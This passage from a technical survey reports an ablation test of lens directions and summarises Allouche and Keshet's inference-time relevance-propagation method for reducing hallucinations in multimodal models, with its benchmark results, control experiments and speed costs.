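A readable list could still be unrelated to the model's answer, so the developers also ran an ablation test. For 30 two-step questions, they removed the direction for the intermediate concept from the activations and sampled eight answers per question before and after. Removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens directions, except on the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the developers changed only the first half of the layers. The test supports the claim that the model uses these directions, but 30 questions is a small sample, and removing a direction may also disturb other information that overlaps with it.

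### Steering a model while it writes

Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use relevance to change a model's output, whereas most uses explain an output the model has already produced. They study models that answer questions about images or sound and sometimes describe things that aren't there. In these models, AttnLRP assigned most of the relevance to the text of the question and little to the image or sound.

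Before the model produces each new token, their method computes the relevance of all input tokens. It then adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers in up to seven small steps, which minimise

−(1/|P|) · Σᵢ log sᵢ + λ · D, summing over the tokens i in P.

P is the set of image or sound tokens, |P| is their number, and sᵢ is token i's share of the relevance after a softmax over all input tokens. D measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, and λ sets how strongly the method penalizes that movement. The method discards the adjustments after each token, and the model's weights never change. Allouche and Keshet call it LIME, but it is unrelated to the surrogate method of that name.

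On a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best rival method reached 87.0%. When the model wrote descriptions, the share with at least one invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%. But the descriptions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were really there (down from 75.2% to 72%), so part of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. On Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, invented objects became rarer (down from 25.6% to 21.2%) without this loss.

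On random questions about a second set of pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 83.5% to 91.7%. MiniCPM-o 4.5, which was already accurate, improved less, from 92.2% to 93.9%.

Allouche and Keshet also tested whether it matters which tokens gain relevance. They repeated the procedure with other targets on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using only questions about objects that were in the picture.

| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
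|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| Raise random tokens | 83.4% |
| Raise all image tokens | 90.4% |
| Raise only the object's tokens | 92.1% |
| Lower all image tokens | 82.7% |
| Lower only the object's tokens | 79.8% |

Raising the relevance of random tokens had almost no effect, so the improvement doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. But the correct answer to every question here was "yes", so a change that made the model more likely to say "yes" would also have raised the score. The main benchmark also includes questions about absent objects, and the improvement there makes this explanation less likely. Lowering the relevance of the whole image reduced the score by less than one percentage point, which is surprisingly little if that relevance measures how much the model depends on the image.

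With seven steps, the method slows LLaVA-1.5-7B by a factor of 9.4. On random questions about the first set of pictures, the method reached 90.3%, while MemVR, a competing method that hardly slows the model, reached 88.5%. With five steps, the method slowed the model by a factor of 6.7, and its lead over MemVR shrank to 0.3 percentage points.
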